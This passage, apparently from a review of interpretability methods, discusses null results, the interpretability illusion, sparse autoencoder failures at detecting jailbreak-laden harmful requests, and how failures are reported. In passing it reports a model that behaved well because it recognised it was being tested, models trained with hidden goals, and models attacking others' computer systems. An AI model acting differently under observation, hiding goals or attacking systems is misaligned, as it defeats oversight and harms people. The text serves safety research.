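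Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels that recorded which option each cue named, then fitted a new direction with the same procedure. This direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, but passing the test required an upper confidence limit below 50%. The two directions produced edits of similar size, so a larger edit doesn't explain the result. Scrambling also changed which pairs of options appeared together in the fitting data, so the control is strict but not perfectly matched.

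A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed when Eftekharizadeh replaced the activity along the direction instead of erasing it. The effect was about 0.05% as large as the effect of changing the cue. An audit then showed that the edits along the real direction were roughly three times as large as those along the scrambled one and 12 times as large as those along the random one. Scaling every direction to length 1 doesn't prevent this, because the size of the edit depends on how much the activations vary along the direction. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass together with this problem and left the criterion unchanged.

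### When is "not established" too cautious?

Eftekharizadeh's rule that a failed test shows only "not established" is right for the broad claim that the explanation uses the cue somehow. Eftekharizadeh erased information at one later token, but the sentence about the expert was still in the prompt, so the model could read it directly while explaining. The erasure was therefore likely to have a small effect whether or not the explanation used the cue.

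The rule is too cautious for narrower claims. Suppose the hypothesis were that this direction at this token carries at least a tenth of the cue's influence on the explanation. In Qwen3-1.7B, the interval for the effect of erasing it ran from −0.0029 to 0.0030, which excludes 0.1. If a positive control had shown that the same edit could produce an effect of that size, we could reasonably call the narrow hypothesis false.

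Under a blanket rule that a failure can never show more than "not established", researchers would also have to treat 0 of 12 the same as 0 of 200, and they would have no grounds for abandoning a hypothesis after a good test. A better rule lets them conclude that an effect is negligible when the hypothesis names the site and the size of effect it predicts, the whole interval lies within a range they had defined as negligible in advance, and a positive control shows that the method would have detected a larger effect. This conclusion applies only to that site and effect, and doesn't rule out other routes through the model.

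How informative a failure is also depends on what was measured. In one run on Qwen3-1.7B, the measured effect on the written explanation was exactly zero in 1,126 of 1,164 cases. But the model always output its most probable next token, so its probabilities could shift without changing the text. The zeros therefore show only that the edit rarely changed the text, and it may still have affected the computation.

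### The interpretability illusion

Successful interventions need checks too. Makelov and colleagues showed how an edit can work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. For example, suppose a tiny network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and calculates its output as twice the second value plus the third. The output is x, and it comes entirely from the third value. The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

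Now copy activity from another input, x′, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two values. The hidden values become

((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is 2 × (x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. The edit works perfectly without touching the value that carries the signal.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small when it had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They trained directions to carry information about the order of the names, copied activity along these directions between sentences, and measured how much of the correct name's lead over the other name disappeared. They then removed the "disconnected" part of each direction, which cannot affect the MLP's output or later layers, and repeated the test.

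| What they copied | Lead removed, MLP in layer 8 | Lead removed, residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The entire activation | −8% | 124% |
| The trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

Copying only the activation along the MLP direction removed nearly half the lead, but copying the MLP's entire activation slightly increased it. Removing the disconnected part of the direction also eliminated most of the effect. The residual stream direction passed both checks.

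In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They regard these results as ordinary facts about distributed representations, because natural activations vary along disconnected directions too. As a counterexample, they apply the check to the third value in the tiny network. The connected part of its direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With x = 1 and x′ = 5, copying along this part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check rejects the direction that carries the signal.

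The counterexample depends on whether we rescale the connected part of each direction to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' patching formula requires. If we do, the output is 5 and the true direction passes, but so does the misleading direction, because its connected part points the same way. Without rescaling, the true direction keeps 20% of its effect and the misleading one keeps 40%. So the check cannot separate them in this network with or without rescaling, which supports the more general point of Wu and colleagues. However, a network with one output is an extreme case, and the same check clearly separated the two directions in GPT-2.

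Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction removed 47% of the right name's lead but changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. They consider this a failure to find anything relevant. If the model's probability for the right name fell from 50.5% to 50.25%, half the lead would disappear with no change in behaviour. Makelov and colleagues had argued that smaller shifts matter because several components usually contribute to the answer, and three such shifts together would change it. Both the reduction in the lead and the share of changed predictions are worth reporting.

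Another objection is that, in the experiments on landmarks in GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction fitted this way may only return one stored answer, so those results are weaker evidence about how the model recalls facts in general. Despite the dispute, both groups found the information about name order in the residual stream and almost none in the MLP.

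### Assumptions that more data cannot test

An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a measured effect to support a causal conclusion, even with unlimited data. In the MLP experiment, one assumption is that the patch doesn't activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Interpreting a null result from ablation requires assuming, among other things, that the ablation removed every copy of the information. Duhem's argument is about auxiliary assumptions such as these.

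*Position* reports an audit of ten interpretability papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them partially and four did not state them. None included a test that could have refuted a core assumption, though three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a measure such as an ablation effect as causal support without saying what else had to be true, and three did so partially. The other two, which were written mainly to criticise existing methods, kept the issues separate.

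One person chose and coded the ten papers, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. In a follow-up, two coders again found no dedicated section in any of 30 papers, but they read only abstracts and basic details, where such a section would not appear. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partially disclosed its assumptions.

The paper proposes that researchers say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. It acknowledges that these statements could become boilerplate. For failed interventions, the list is most useful if researchers write it before the experiment, because they then know which questions a null result would leave open.

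### Stopping early and choosing what to do

An ordinary 95% interval is valid if the researcher fixes the number of test cases beforehand. But people often look at the results after 100 cases and then decide whether to continue. If they look enough times, the interval will probably exclude the true value at least once.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses confidence sequences, which are series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, however often the results are checked. For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest interval for a fixed number of tests, n, extends √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) either side of the average, where δ is 0.05. The simplest confidence sequence replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²), which divides the 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points. After 200 tests, the margin is 0.19 instead of 0.10.

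A more complex version narrows the interval when the scores vary little. Asiaee used it on a circuit of 13 attention heads for the name task in GPT-2 small. It took 102 tests to show that the circuit restored at least 90% of the model's normal behaviour, compared with 1,875 for the simple version. A researcher testing for a negligible effect can likewise stop once the interval's upper limit falls below the chosen threshold. If the planned tests run out first, the result is inconclusive.

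A narrow interval still applies only to the interventions tested. One simplified image classifier agreed with the original in 99% of cases when Asiaee swapped each retained unit with 10% probability, but in only 69% at 50% probability. Asiaee also notes that the method deals with estimation, not identification, so it would not have detected the misleading direction in the tiny network.

Even an accurate estimate can lead to a poor intervention. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) tests internal estimates by the actions they lead to. In one task, a method had to choose which attention heads to remove from GPT-2 small to lower the correct name's logit lead by a target amount. Including interactions between groups of heads reduced the error in predicting average effects by 19%, but the chosen removals came only 0.1% closer to the target. One set of heads may lower the lead by 1 logit on every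 prompt, while another lowers it by 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the rest. Both average 1, but the first set is a much better choice if the target is 1.

Erramilli trained a method to predict the distance from the target directly. Its choices missed the target by 18.5% less than those based on average effects, and beat leaving the model alone by 10.9%. With a target of 0.5 logits, however, it did 46% worse than leaving the model alone, although it still beat the method based on averages. Comparing only different edits would not reveal this, so experiments should always include "do nothing" as an option.

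## When do repeated failures count against the tool?

A failure that survives these checks counts against one hypothesis, such as the claim that a certain direction represents flattery. When hypotheses from the same tool keep failing, we have reason to doubt the tool itself. A tool is sound, as we use the term here, if its hypotheses are good enough to help with the tasks people use it for. Even a sound tool can fail often, and an unsound one can occasionally produce a good hypothesis, so a short run of failures doesn't show whether a tool is sound.

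### Three failures or one?

Suppose a research group starts 70% confident that a tool is sound. A project based on it has a 50% chance of failing if the tool is sound and an 85% chance if it isn't. (These numbers are invented.) The starting odds are 7 to 3, and each independent failure multiplies them by 0.5/0.85, or about 0.59. After three failures the odds are about 0.47, so the group's confidence has fallen to 32%.

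But the three projects might share a faulty step. If they all relied on the same badly trained sparse autoencoder, the second and third failures add no evidence beyond the first, and confidence falls only to 0.58.

Usually nobody knows whether the failures share a fault. In the table, there is some chance that a common fault ruins every project, whether or not the tool is sound. Otherwise, the projects succeed or fail independently. Each project's overall probability of failure is still 0.5 or 0.85.

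| Chance of a common fault | After one failure | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

If there is a 30% chance that the projects share a fault, the third failure doesn't lower confidence in the tool at all, because each failure in an unbroken run makes a shared fault more likely. As with repeated runs of a single experiment, the group would learn more from a project that used a different autoencoder, model and task than from another similar one.

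In this example, one success multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.15, or about 3.3, which more than offsets two failures. A group with two failures and one success would end up at 0.73, slightly more confident than when it started. It is therefore worth checking carefully whether a reported success is real.

### Detecting harmful intent

The best-documented decision to downgrade an interpretability tool came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team in 2025, after a detection experiment. The experiment didn't intervene on the model, so a poorly chosen steering strength or self-repair can't explain the result.

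Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders could help recognise requests with harmful intent, including kinds missing from the training data. They expected a classifier built on a few meaningful features to do this well. It should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in its training data than an ordinary linear probe, which uses the whole activation vector.

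The researchers used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and 4,046 training prompts. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts combined harmful text with an innocent instruction, such as to count its words. The test on unfamiliar data used different datasets, jailbreaks and innocent instructions, such as to repeat the text in capitals.

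The score was the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. No single feature could fit even the training data. About 20 features together fit it and did nearly perfectly on new prompts of the familiar kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite.

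One possible fault was that the autoencoders had been trained on ordinary text instead of conversations. Smith and colleagues trained them further on chat data, which closed about half the gap. Training new autoencoders entirely on chat data worked about as well. So the training data was part of the problem, but correcting it didn't close the whole gap.

Linear probes trained on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations scored only about 0.001 to 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations when tested on familiar prompts, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoders had apparently discarded information that mattered mainly for the unfamiliar prompts.

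Smith and colleagues could not say exactly why the features did badly. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have struggled. The autoencoders may have learned the relevant concepts poorly or missed some of them, and better training might fix that. Or the dictionary may represent accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones, so choosing a few features would not protect against the accidental ones. They guessed that all three contributed.

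The autoencoders did help prepare the experiment. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Removing them also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have relied on them, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

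The team called the result disheartening but did not think it was enough reason to change course. It lowered the priority of research on improving autoencoders only after also considering failures in other groups' work on probing, unlearning and steering, known defects such as missing features, and the shortage of convincing successes.

### 113 datasets and better baselines

The probing result DeepMind's team had in mind comes from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 classification tasks, ranging from whether a headline appeared on the front page to whether one sentence follows from another. They then looked for conditions where a few meaningful features should help: very little training data, classes of very unequal size, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

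In the first two conditions, the researchers tested whether autoencoder features would help someone choosing a classifier. They trained five standard kinds, chose the one that did best on validation data, and recorded its score on test data. They then repeated the choice with classifiers based on autoencoder features added to the candidates. Useful features should have raised the test score. In the other two conditions, validation data would have been misleading, so they compared one feature-based classifier directly with a standard linear one. Autoencoder features gave no overall advantage in any of the four conditions and beat the standard methods on only 2.2% of datasets.

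Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a slight advantage for autoencoders on one biology task. They used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the last token. When Kantamneni's group also used the whole prompt, the share of datasets on which autoencoders did better rose to 19.6%, but the standard methods still used only the last token. When the standard methods could also combine information from the whole prompt, the share fell to 8.7%.

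In a post about the paper, Kantamneni and Engels say they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" until they found a stronger baseline. They had wanted the autoencoders to outperform the baselines. In the arithmetic above, each of these early results would have counted as a success and cancelled out more than two failures.

Some of the failures had an identifiable cause. One feature, described as detecting mentions of living rooms, scored 0.99 at recognising the phrase "living room" in English sentences, but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. It was not active on the French phrase. The feature evidently responded to English words for a living room, although its label did not specify a language.

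Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs were better at rebuilding activations from few features, but their improvement as classifiers was too small to distinguish from chance. This weakens the case that ordinary progress in training will fix the tool. The researchers caution that classification is only a proxy for usefulness, and that even a perfect set of features might offer only a mild advantage over a linear probe.

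These failures are not fully independent of one another. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies of detection, and Arthur Conmy worked on both DeepMind's study and the biology unlearning experiments. The main experiments on detection, unlearning and steering all used Gemma models. The steering results also improved when other researchers chose features by their effects. But Kantamneni and colleagues obtained similar results in a Llama model with a different set of autoencoders, and a fault in the steering method can't explain the detection failures. It seems fair to count the failures as more than one independent piece of evidence but fewer than four.

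### Did the experiment test sparse autoencoders?

The two detection studies also share the assumption that a classifier using a few meaningful concepts will cope better with unfamiliar data. In the discussion under DeepMind's post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the experiment had really tested this broader hypothesis, which isn't specific to autoencoders or even to neural networks. He would not have been surprised if a perfect autoencoder, with nothing missing and every feature understandable, had also failed to beat a linear probe.

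If so, the failure was almost as probable with a good autoencoder as with a bad one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Another commenter in the same discussion suggested that this could happen if the model's concept of harm differs slightly from the one used to label the prompts. A feature that captured the model's concept exactly would then be a worse classifier but a better explanation. A fairer test would be whether the feature predicts the model's behavior, such as whether it refuses a prompt.

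A respondent from DeepMind said that the change in priorities rested on all the evidence together, and that team members disagreed about how much weight this experiment deserved. But people care about detecting harmful intent, so if linear probes can do it and autoencoders can't, that still counts against autoencoders as a practical tool. The respondent would have been content with a score slightly below the linear probe's, but took the size of the gap as a sign that the autoencoders had not found the right concepts.

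Marks's objection weakens the comparison between a few features and a linear probe, but not every result in these studies. The probes trained on reconstructed activations could use the whole vector, so their lower scores didn't depend on the idea that fewer concepts generalise better. Those scores are direct evidence that the autoencoders lose relevant information. The objection also doesn't affect the finding that the living-room feature stops working in French, because that finding is about one feature, not classifiers in general.

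Marks proposed a different use of autoencoders as a fairer test, in which a person reads the feature labels and decides which features a classifier may use. He also accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts should change their minds a lot. He had never expected such a list, and thought that interpretability would have to be useful in a vague and approximate form if it was to be useful at all. Two people can therefore reasonably change their minds by different amounts after the same failure if they expected different things from a sound autoencoder.

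### Random networks with good scores

How much repeated failures count against a tool also depends on how confident researchers were in it at the start, and some of the reasons for confidence in autoencoders were weak. Researchers often judge an autoencoder by how well a language model can describe its features. The model describes a feature, then judges whether the tokens marked in a set of passages match that description. If it is usually right, the feature counts as interpretable.

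*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to Pythia models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters and to copies with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. In many settings, especially in the larger models, autoencoders trained on the copies scored about as well as those trained on the real models, and were often about as good at rebuilding activations. The test did have some sensitivity. When the researchers gave the model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation, the descriptions did little better than chance.

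A random network can score well because it still responds differently to each word, and a feature that is active only on the word "serendipitous" is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different words. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, the features mostly remained tied to one or a few words.

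Autoencoders find something in trained models that isn't there in random ones, but the usual scores don't reflect it. This counts mainly against the scores and only indirectly against the autoencoders. A high score is almost as likely when a model has learned no concepts as when it has, so it is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found any. A group that was 70% confident largely because of such scores should have started with less confidence. If it had started at 50%, three independent failures would have lowered its confidence to 17%.

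### What researchers have done with SAEs since

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained that the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would instead choose problems relevant to safety and measure its progress on concrete tasks. The team regretted working for much of 2024 on how accurately autoencoders rebuild activations from few features, because nobody knew how useful a given level of accuracy made them. A few experiments on real tasks had been far more informative.

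The team still considers autoencoders powerful for finding things nobody was looking for. Its examples include features that reflect whether a model knows facts about a person or thing, and a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. When researchers already know what they want to study, the team recommends collecting examples of it instead. An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports this advice. Anthropic had found no misaligned behaviour in its tests, but the model often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8% of cases. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoder features did no better.

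Even successes in discovery should be compared with baselines. Marks, who worked on the hidden-goal experiment, reported that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to autoencoders there. Kantamneni and colleagues used an autoencoder to discover that many sentences in a standard grammar dataset had the wrong label, then found that an ordinary linear classifier could reveal the same problem. Using the classifier took more work, though, because labels and example texts for the autoencoder's features were already available online.

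Anthropic has continued to use autoencoders while developing other tools, as three articles in *Circuits Updates* show. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) call autoencoders valuable and introduce a version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour, which could help fix one of the main weaknesses of autoencoders. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improve a separate technique, the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers.

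The individual neurons already in a model's MLPs are another, much older possible replacement, and they require no extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. If these results hold up, training an autoencoder will be justified only if it also outperforms the neurons.

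### Does failure to control a model count against understanding it?

The argument about autoencoders is part of a wider dispute. Some researchers think people should be able to do something with an explanation of a model, and that an explanation nobody can ever use is probably wrong or empty. Others think an explanation can be right even if nobody can use it to change the model.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) take the first side, with qualifications, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They want to judge interpretability research partly by whether it changes people's decisions and whether those decisions turn out well. Besides edits, such decisions could include a doctor distrusting a diagnosis or an engineer passing a difficult case to another model. They mainly argue that real use makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves. A method that beats only other interpretability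 methods may still be worse than a prompt, and an apparent insight may be an artefact of the analysis. They accept that exploratory work without an immediate use is still necessary.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, explain why failed control can undermine an explanation. Someone who claims that a feature causes a fault should be able to predict what changing the feature will do and say which result would prove the claim wrong. Features whose effects spread to other behaviours or vary between similar inputs often fail that standard. They may be only correlated directions rather than stable parts of the model, in which case they aren't much use for debugging.

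David Bau, however, has defended curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will turn out to be useful. Orgad and colleagues cite this argument without rejecting it. More directly, understanding a system doesn't always make it possible to control it. Seismologists can explain earthquakes but can't stop them, which doesn't refute plate tectonics because the theory never implied that they could. Similarly, a correct account of a language model sometimes implies that an intervention will fail. Researchers correctly predicted, for example, that steering would barely affect Phi-4. Control is also possible with a very incomplete picture of what is happening inside a model, which is all that researchers had when they steered Claude Sonnet 4.5.

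Whether failed control counts against an explanation depends on what the explanation predicted, and the same is true of a feature's label. Suppose someone claims that a model uses a direction to decide whether to refuse, but ablating the direction doesn't have the predicted effect. If they then say only that the direction is active on harmful requests, they have dropped the causal claim, which was most of what made the explanation interesting.

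The two sides are closer than they appear, because a practical test can measure prediction instead of control. Google DeepMind counts any falsifiable prediction based on an explanation as a suitable task, such as predicting which small prompt change will stop an unwanted behaviour. It also warns against optimising too hard for one test. A lie detector that reacts only when a model explicitly plans to lie could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every subtle deception. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026), a forum post, goes further and criticises the whole idea of judging interpretability by empirical progress on such tasks.

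### Can safety depend on interpretability?

In 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott argued against relying on mechanistic interpretability for safety. Some of the strongest support for that conclusion comes from people who built the field. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. Google DeepMind lists some of the obstacles: autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing, self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to interpret, and models now act over many steps with tools, so there is far more to explain.

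These obstacles matter most when the aim is to show that a model has no hidden problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal. The auditor's tool detects 60% of such goals and raises a false alarm in 5% of models without one. An alarm raises the probability of a hidden goal from 20% to 75%, which is ample reason to investigate. If the tool finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 10%, which is too high to rule out a hidden goal.

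This is a good argument against treating interpretability as a guarantee, but not against using it. The alternatives have their own gaps, and some are growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes how Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks by breaking them into parts, and now puts more weight on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

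Another reason is that models have misbehaved in the real world, including by attacking other people's computer systems, and someone has to find out why. Lindsey points out that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An explanation can be valuable even if no one can correct the behaviour by clamping a feature. So both laboratories have moved towards practical use, but neither treats controlling the model as the only worthwhile use.

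### Repair, replace or stop

Repairing the tool makes sense when its failures point to a particular fault and correcting that fault improves results on the task itself. DeepMind's autoencoders, for example, lacked chat data, and adding it closed half the gap. A better reconstruction score isn't enough to justify a repair, because eight successive designs produced no clear improvement in classification. Selecting features by their effects is a more promising repair for steering.

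If a simpler method already does the job, it is better to replace the tool for that job, even if the tool could be repaired. For example, an engineer who has to detect harmful requests and has labelled examples should train a linear probe instead of using an autoencoder. The probe's success is little evidence about whether autoencoders are sound, but the engineer can choose the probe without settling that question. A probe may not be an option when there are no examples to learn from, as when an auditor doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

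A tool can fail at control and still be useful for discovery. Control requires the right feature and the right effect on every input, with little damage elsewhere. A discovery tool only has to suggest possibilities that someone then checks by other means. If one suggestion in ten is correct and each takes an hour to check, an auditor will find a real problem every ten hours on average. With the same success rate, clamping features would be a very poor way to fix a model, because nine in ten would not do what their labels imply.

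Abandoning a tool is harder to justify from failures alone, because even an unsound tool sometimes works. In the opening example, the first project had a 40% chance of success. After three independent failures, the next one still has a 26% chance. That may be enough to justify a small project with no good alternative, but not a large one where a linear probe could be used instead. DeepMind's team made a similar judgement when it decided that autoencoders were not useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort, though it did not call them useless.

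The standard should be much higher when the tool is part of the case for releasing a model. A developer who relies on a clamp to prevent dangerous behaviour should drop it after a single well-checked failure in realistic conditions, unless another safeguard covers the same risk. An auditor can keep using the same autoencoder to look for problems, as long as nobody treats finding none as evidence of safety without knowing how often the tool misses them.

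## How can research groups record and share failures?

Whether a tool's failures count against it depends on how many there have been. Published papers are a poor guide to that number because researchers tend to write up only the interventions that work. As a result, other groups repeat the same failures, and readers overestimate how well interventions work.

### How missing failures mislead readers

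Suppose that 20 groups each try to reduce flattery by subtracting a direction, and that five succeed. All five publish, but only one of the other 15 does. Someone who reads the six papers sees a success rate of 83%, when the true rate is 25%. If p is the true rate, s is the share of successes that groups publish and f is the share of failures they publish, then

published success rate = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

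Here s is 1 and f is 1/15. With the same values, a method that worked half the time would appear to work 94% of the time. The second method works twice as often as the first, but they look almost the same in the papers.

Missing failures also make weak evidence look strong. In the earlier flattery example, subtracting a wrong direction reduced flattery 20% of the time. If all 20 groups had the wrong direction, the chance of five or more successes would be 37%, so the full record is not surprising. But the chance of at least five successes in only six attempts would be 0.16%. A reader who treated the six papers as the full record would be almost certain that the groups had found the right direction.

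In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Lee (2026) points out that researchers often don't know they are repeating a failure. They will probably find a paper that reports the same success, but an abandoned project leaves no paper to find. Lee cites a study by Franco and colleagues of a set of social science experiments, in which researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results. In a field closer to interpretability, McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids. They found that 93% of the articles claimed to beat the standard methods, but 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines.

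Nobody seems to have made a similar count for interpretability, but Kantamneni and Engels (2025) remarked that there were "surprisingly few negative results" on whether sparse autoencoders help with practical tasks. Their post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes how they came to see "a rigorous negative" as a contribution in itself.

### Pass marks fixed in advance

One way to keep failures from going unreported is to write down what would count as a failure before looking at the data. Agarwal and colleagues did this in their study of sign errors, which is why we know about their six misses as well as their 23 successes.

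A fixed pass mark also makes it harder to describe a failure as a partial success. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained several copies of a tiny transformer from different random starting points and tested whether an explanation of one copy also fitted the others. To pass, the explanation had to predict the effects of changing individual components with a correlation above 0.99. Across copies, the correlation was 0.52 to 0.69. McCann treated this as a failure and looked for the cause, though many researchers would have called it moderate support.

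The copies performed the same computation in different internal coordinates. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations less accurately than a constant guess. After a single rotation of the activations, it did almost as well as on the original copy. Without the rotation, the failure would have looked like evidence that the two copies had learned different features.

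Fixing a pass mark stops researchers from moving it later, but it doesn't make the test hard. McCann credits the pass marks with making failures "sharp instead of negotiable", but admits that some of them were impossible to fail. The first method for predicting the effects within a single copy never reached a correlation above 0.585. McCann replaced it with one that is mathematically equivalent to the measurement, so the new correlation of over 0.9995 shows only that the code works.

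### Prediction ledgers

Researchers who make many predictions can list them all in a ledger with a verdict for each. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained small language models that first learned to use "she" after a girl's name and then stopped, even though the training text still contained examples of the rule. They edited the training text to see whether they could destroy the rule where it normally survived and restore it where it normally disappeared. Of their 42 registered predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored.

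Li and Sreedhar counted a prediction as unscoreable if the measurement failed a check they had specified beforehand, or if an edit damaged unrelated abilities. For example, one edit destroyed the rule in all three training runs, as predicted, but it damaged other abilities in two of them, so they didn't count it as a success. Two predictions about how often the rule had to appear in the text were wrong, and they later found that their counting program had missed every girl's name in the web text. They reported the fault but left both predictions marked as failed.

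Li and Sreedhar had also named seven results that would refute some of their main claims, and two of them occurred. One was that adding examples of the rule would fail to bring it back. There was no valid recovery even when the examples were three times as dense as in another set of texts where the rule survived. Many of the examples may have arrived too late in training, so Li and Sreedhar registered a dated amendment and tried again with all the added examples placed before the point where the rule usually collapsed. The rule did not recover in any of the three runs. This was a legitimate attempt to rescue the hypothesis because it made a new prediction that could fail, and the ledger records that the prediction failed.

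The categories in a ledger affect how successful a study looks. Li and Sreedhar's predictions passed 52% of the time, or 65% excluding the unscoreable ones. *LawKAN* (2026), a study of specialised network layers, lists 130 predictions. Of these, 83 met their threshold, 14 were right only about the direction, 29 were wrong and 4 produced no verdict. Counting the 14 as successes would raise the success rate from 64% to 75%.

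*Reading the Gate* (2026), which examines why merging models can fail, records how confident the researchers were in each of 14 predictions. Seven held, four failed and three had mixed results. With enough predictions, a reader can check how well the researchers' confidence matches the results. If only half of the predictions they thought 80% likely come true, the reader should discount their confidence next time.

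### Reporting everything a search tried

A ledger works best when researchers know what they want to test. If they are searching for any pattern, they can publish the whole search. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports on 141 hypotheses about models trained on gene activity in cells. An AI system proposed each hypothesis, wrote the code to test it, and used the results to choose what to try next.

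About 70 hypotheses had clearly negative results and 30 had inconclusive ones. Another 40 had results in the right direction, but only about 27 of those held up under their main control, and fewer than 15 held up under the strictest one. A paper that reported only those 40 would have given a very different impression.

At least 15 hypotheses had large effects that vanished under stricter controls. In all six groups of tests, one of these hypotheses improved predictions of which genes regulate each other, by one of the largest amounts in the project, but it beat its controls in only one group. We shouldn't expect the same success rate in language models, because many of the hypotheses built on earlier ones and the tests mostly looked for patterns in the models' representations without intervening on them.

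### Laboratory updates and workshops

Some failures are useful but too small for a paper. In April 2024, Google DeepMind published a collection of short reports that included replications and negative results, and asked readers to treat them like ideas a colleague might share at a lab meeting. The team took the format from Anthropic's monthly updates, and one of the reports tested a suggestion from Anthropic's January update.

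The suggested training technique, "ghost grads", was meant to revive autoencoder features that never activate. DeepMind's team found that it worked less well than an existing technique. It became competitive when they scaled its influence by the share of features that were inactive, but they still saw no compelling reason to switch. Other groups could learn about the problem and a partial fix within about three months, without waiting for a paper.

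Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also reported their experiment on detecting harmful intent in an informal update. They didn't think it was a good fit for a paper. The experiment contributed to their team's decision to do less work on autoencoders. If they had published only papers, other researchers might have heard about the change in priorities without being able to see or dispute this part of the evidence.

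Workshops are a more formal place to share failures. *Reproducibility* (2025) recommends more funding for conference workshops that encourage researchers to write up negative results, but gives no evidence that such workshops have changed what people publish.

### Proposals for reviews and databases

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a website where people could keep reviewing a claim long after it is published. Lan and colleagues start with two papers that contradicted each other on how small networks perform a kind of abstract arithmetic. A third paper later found that both were partly right but had used methods that weren't comparable.

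Corrections and failed replications often appear in forum comments, social media threads or private messages, where few people find them. For example, one commenter retested the name circuit in GPT-2 with a stricter method and reported that the circuit recovered only a fraction of the original effect. The proposed website would collect such results, link each claim to the evidence it relies on, and warn people following a claim if one of its assumptions turned out to be false. When Hase and colleagues published their results, such a system could have alerted anyone relying on ROME's success as evidence of where facts are stored.

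Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. Researchers first register a prediction and test it on new models. They then intervene on the mechanism at several strengths, with controls, and finally check whether the claim holds in a different setting without adjusting anything. Bugaud applied the procedure to small recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time, and rejected 13 of 15 hypotheses. These networks are much simpler than language models.

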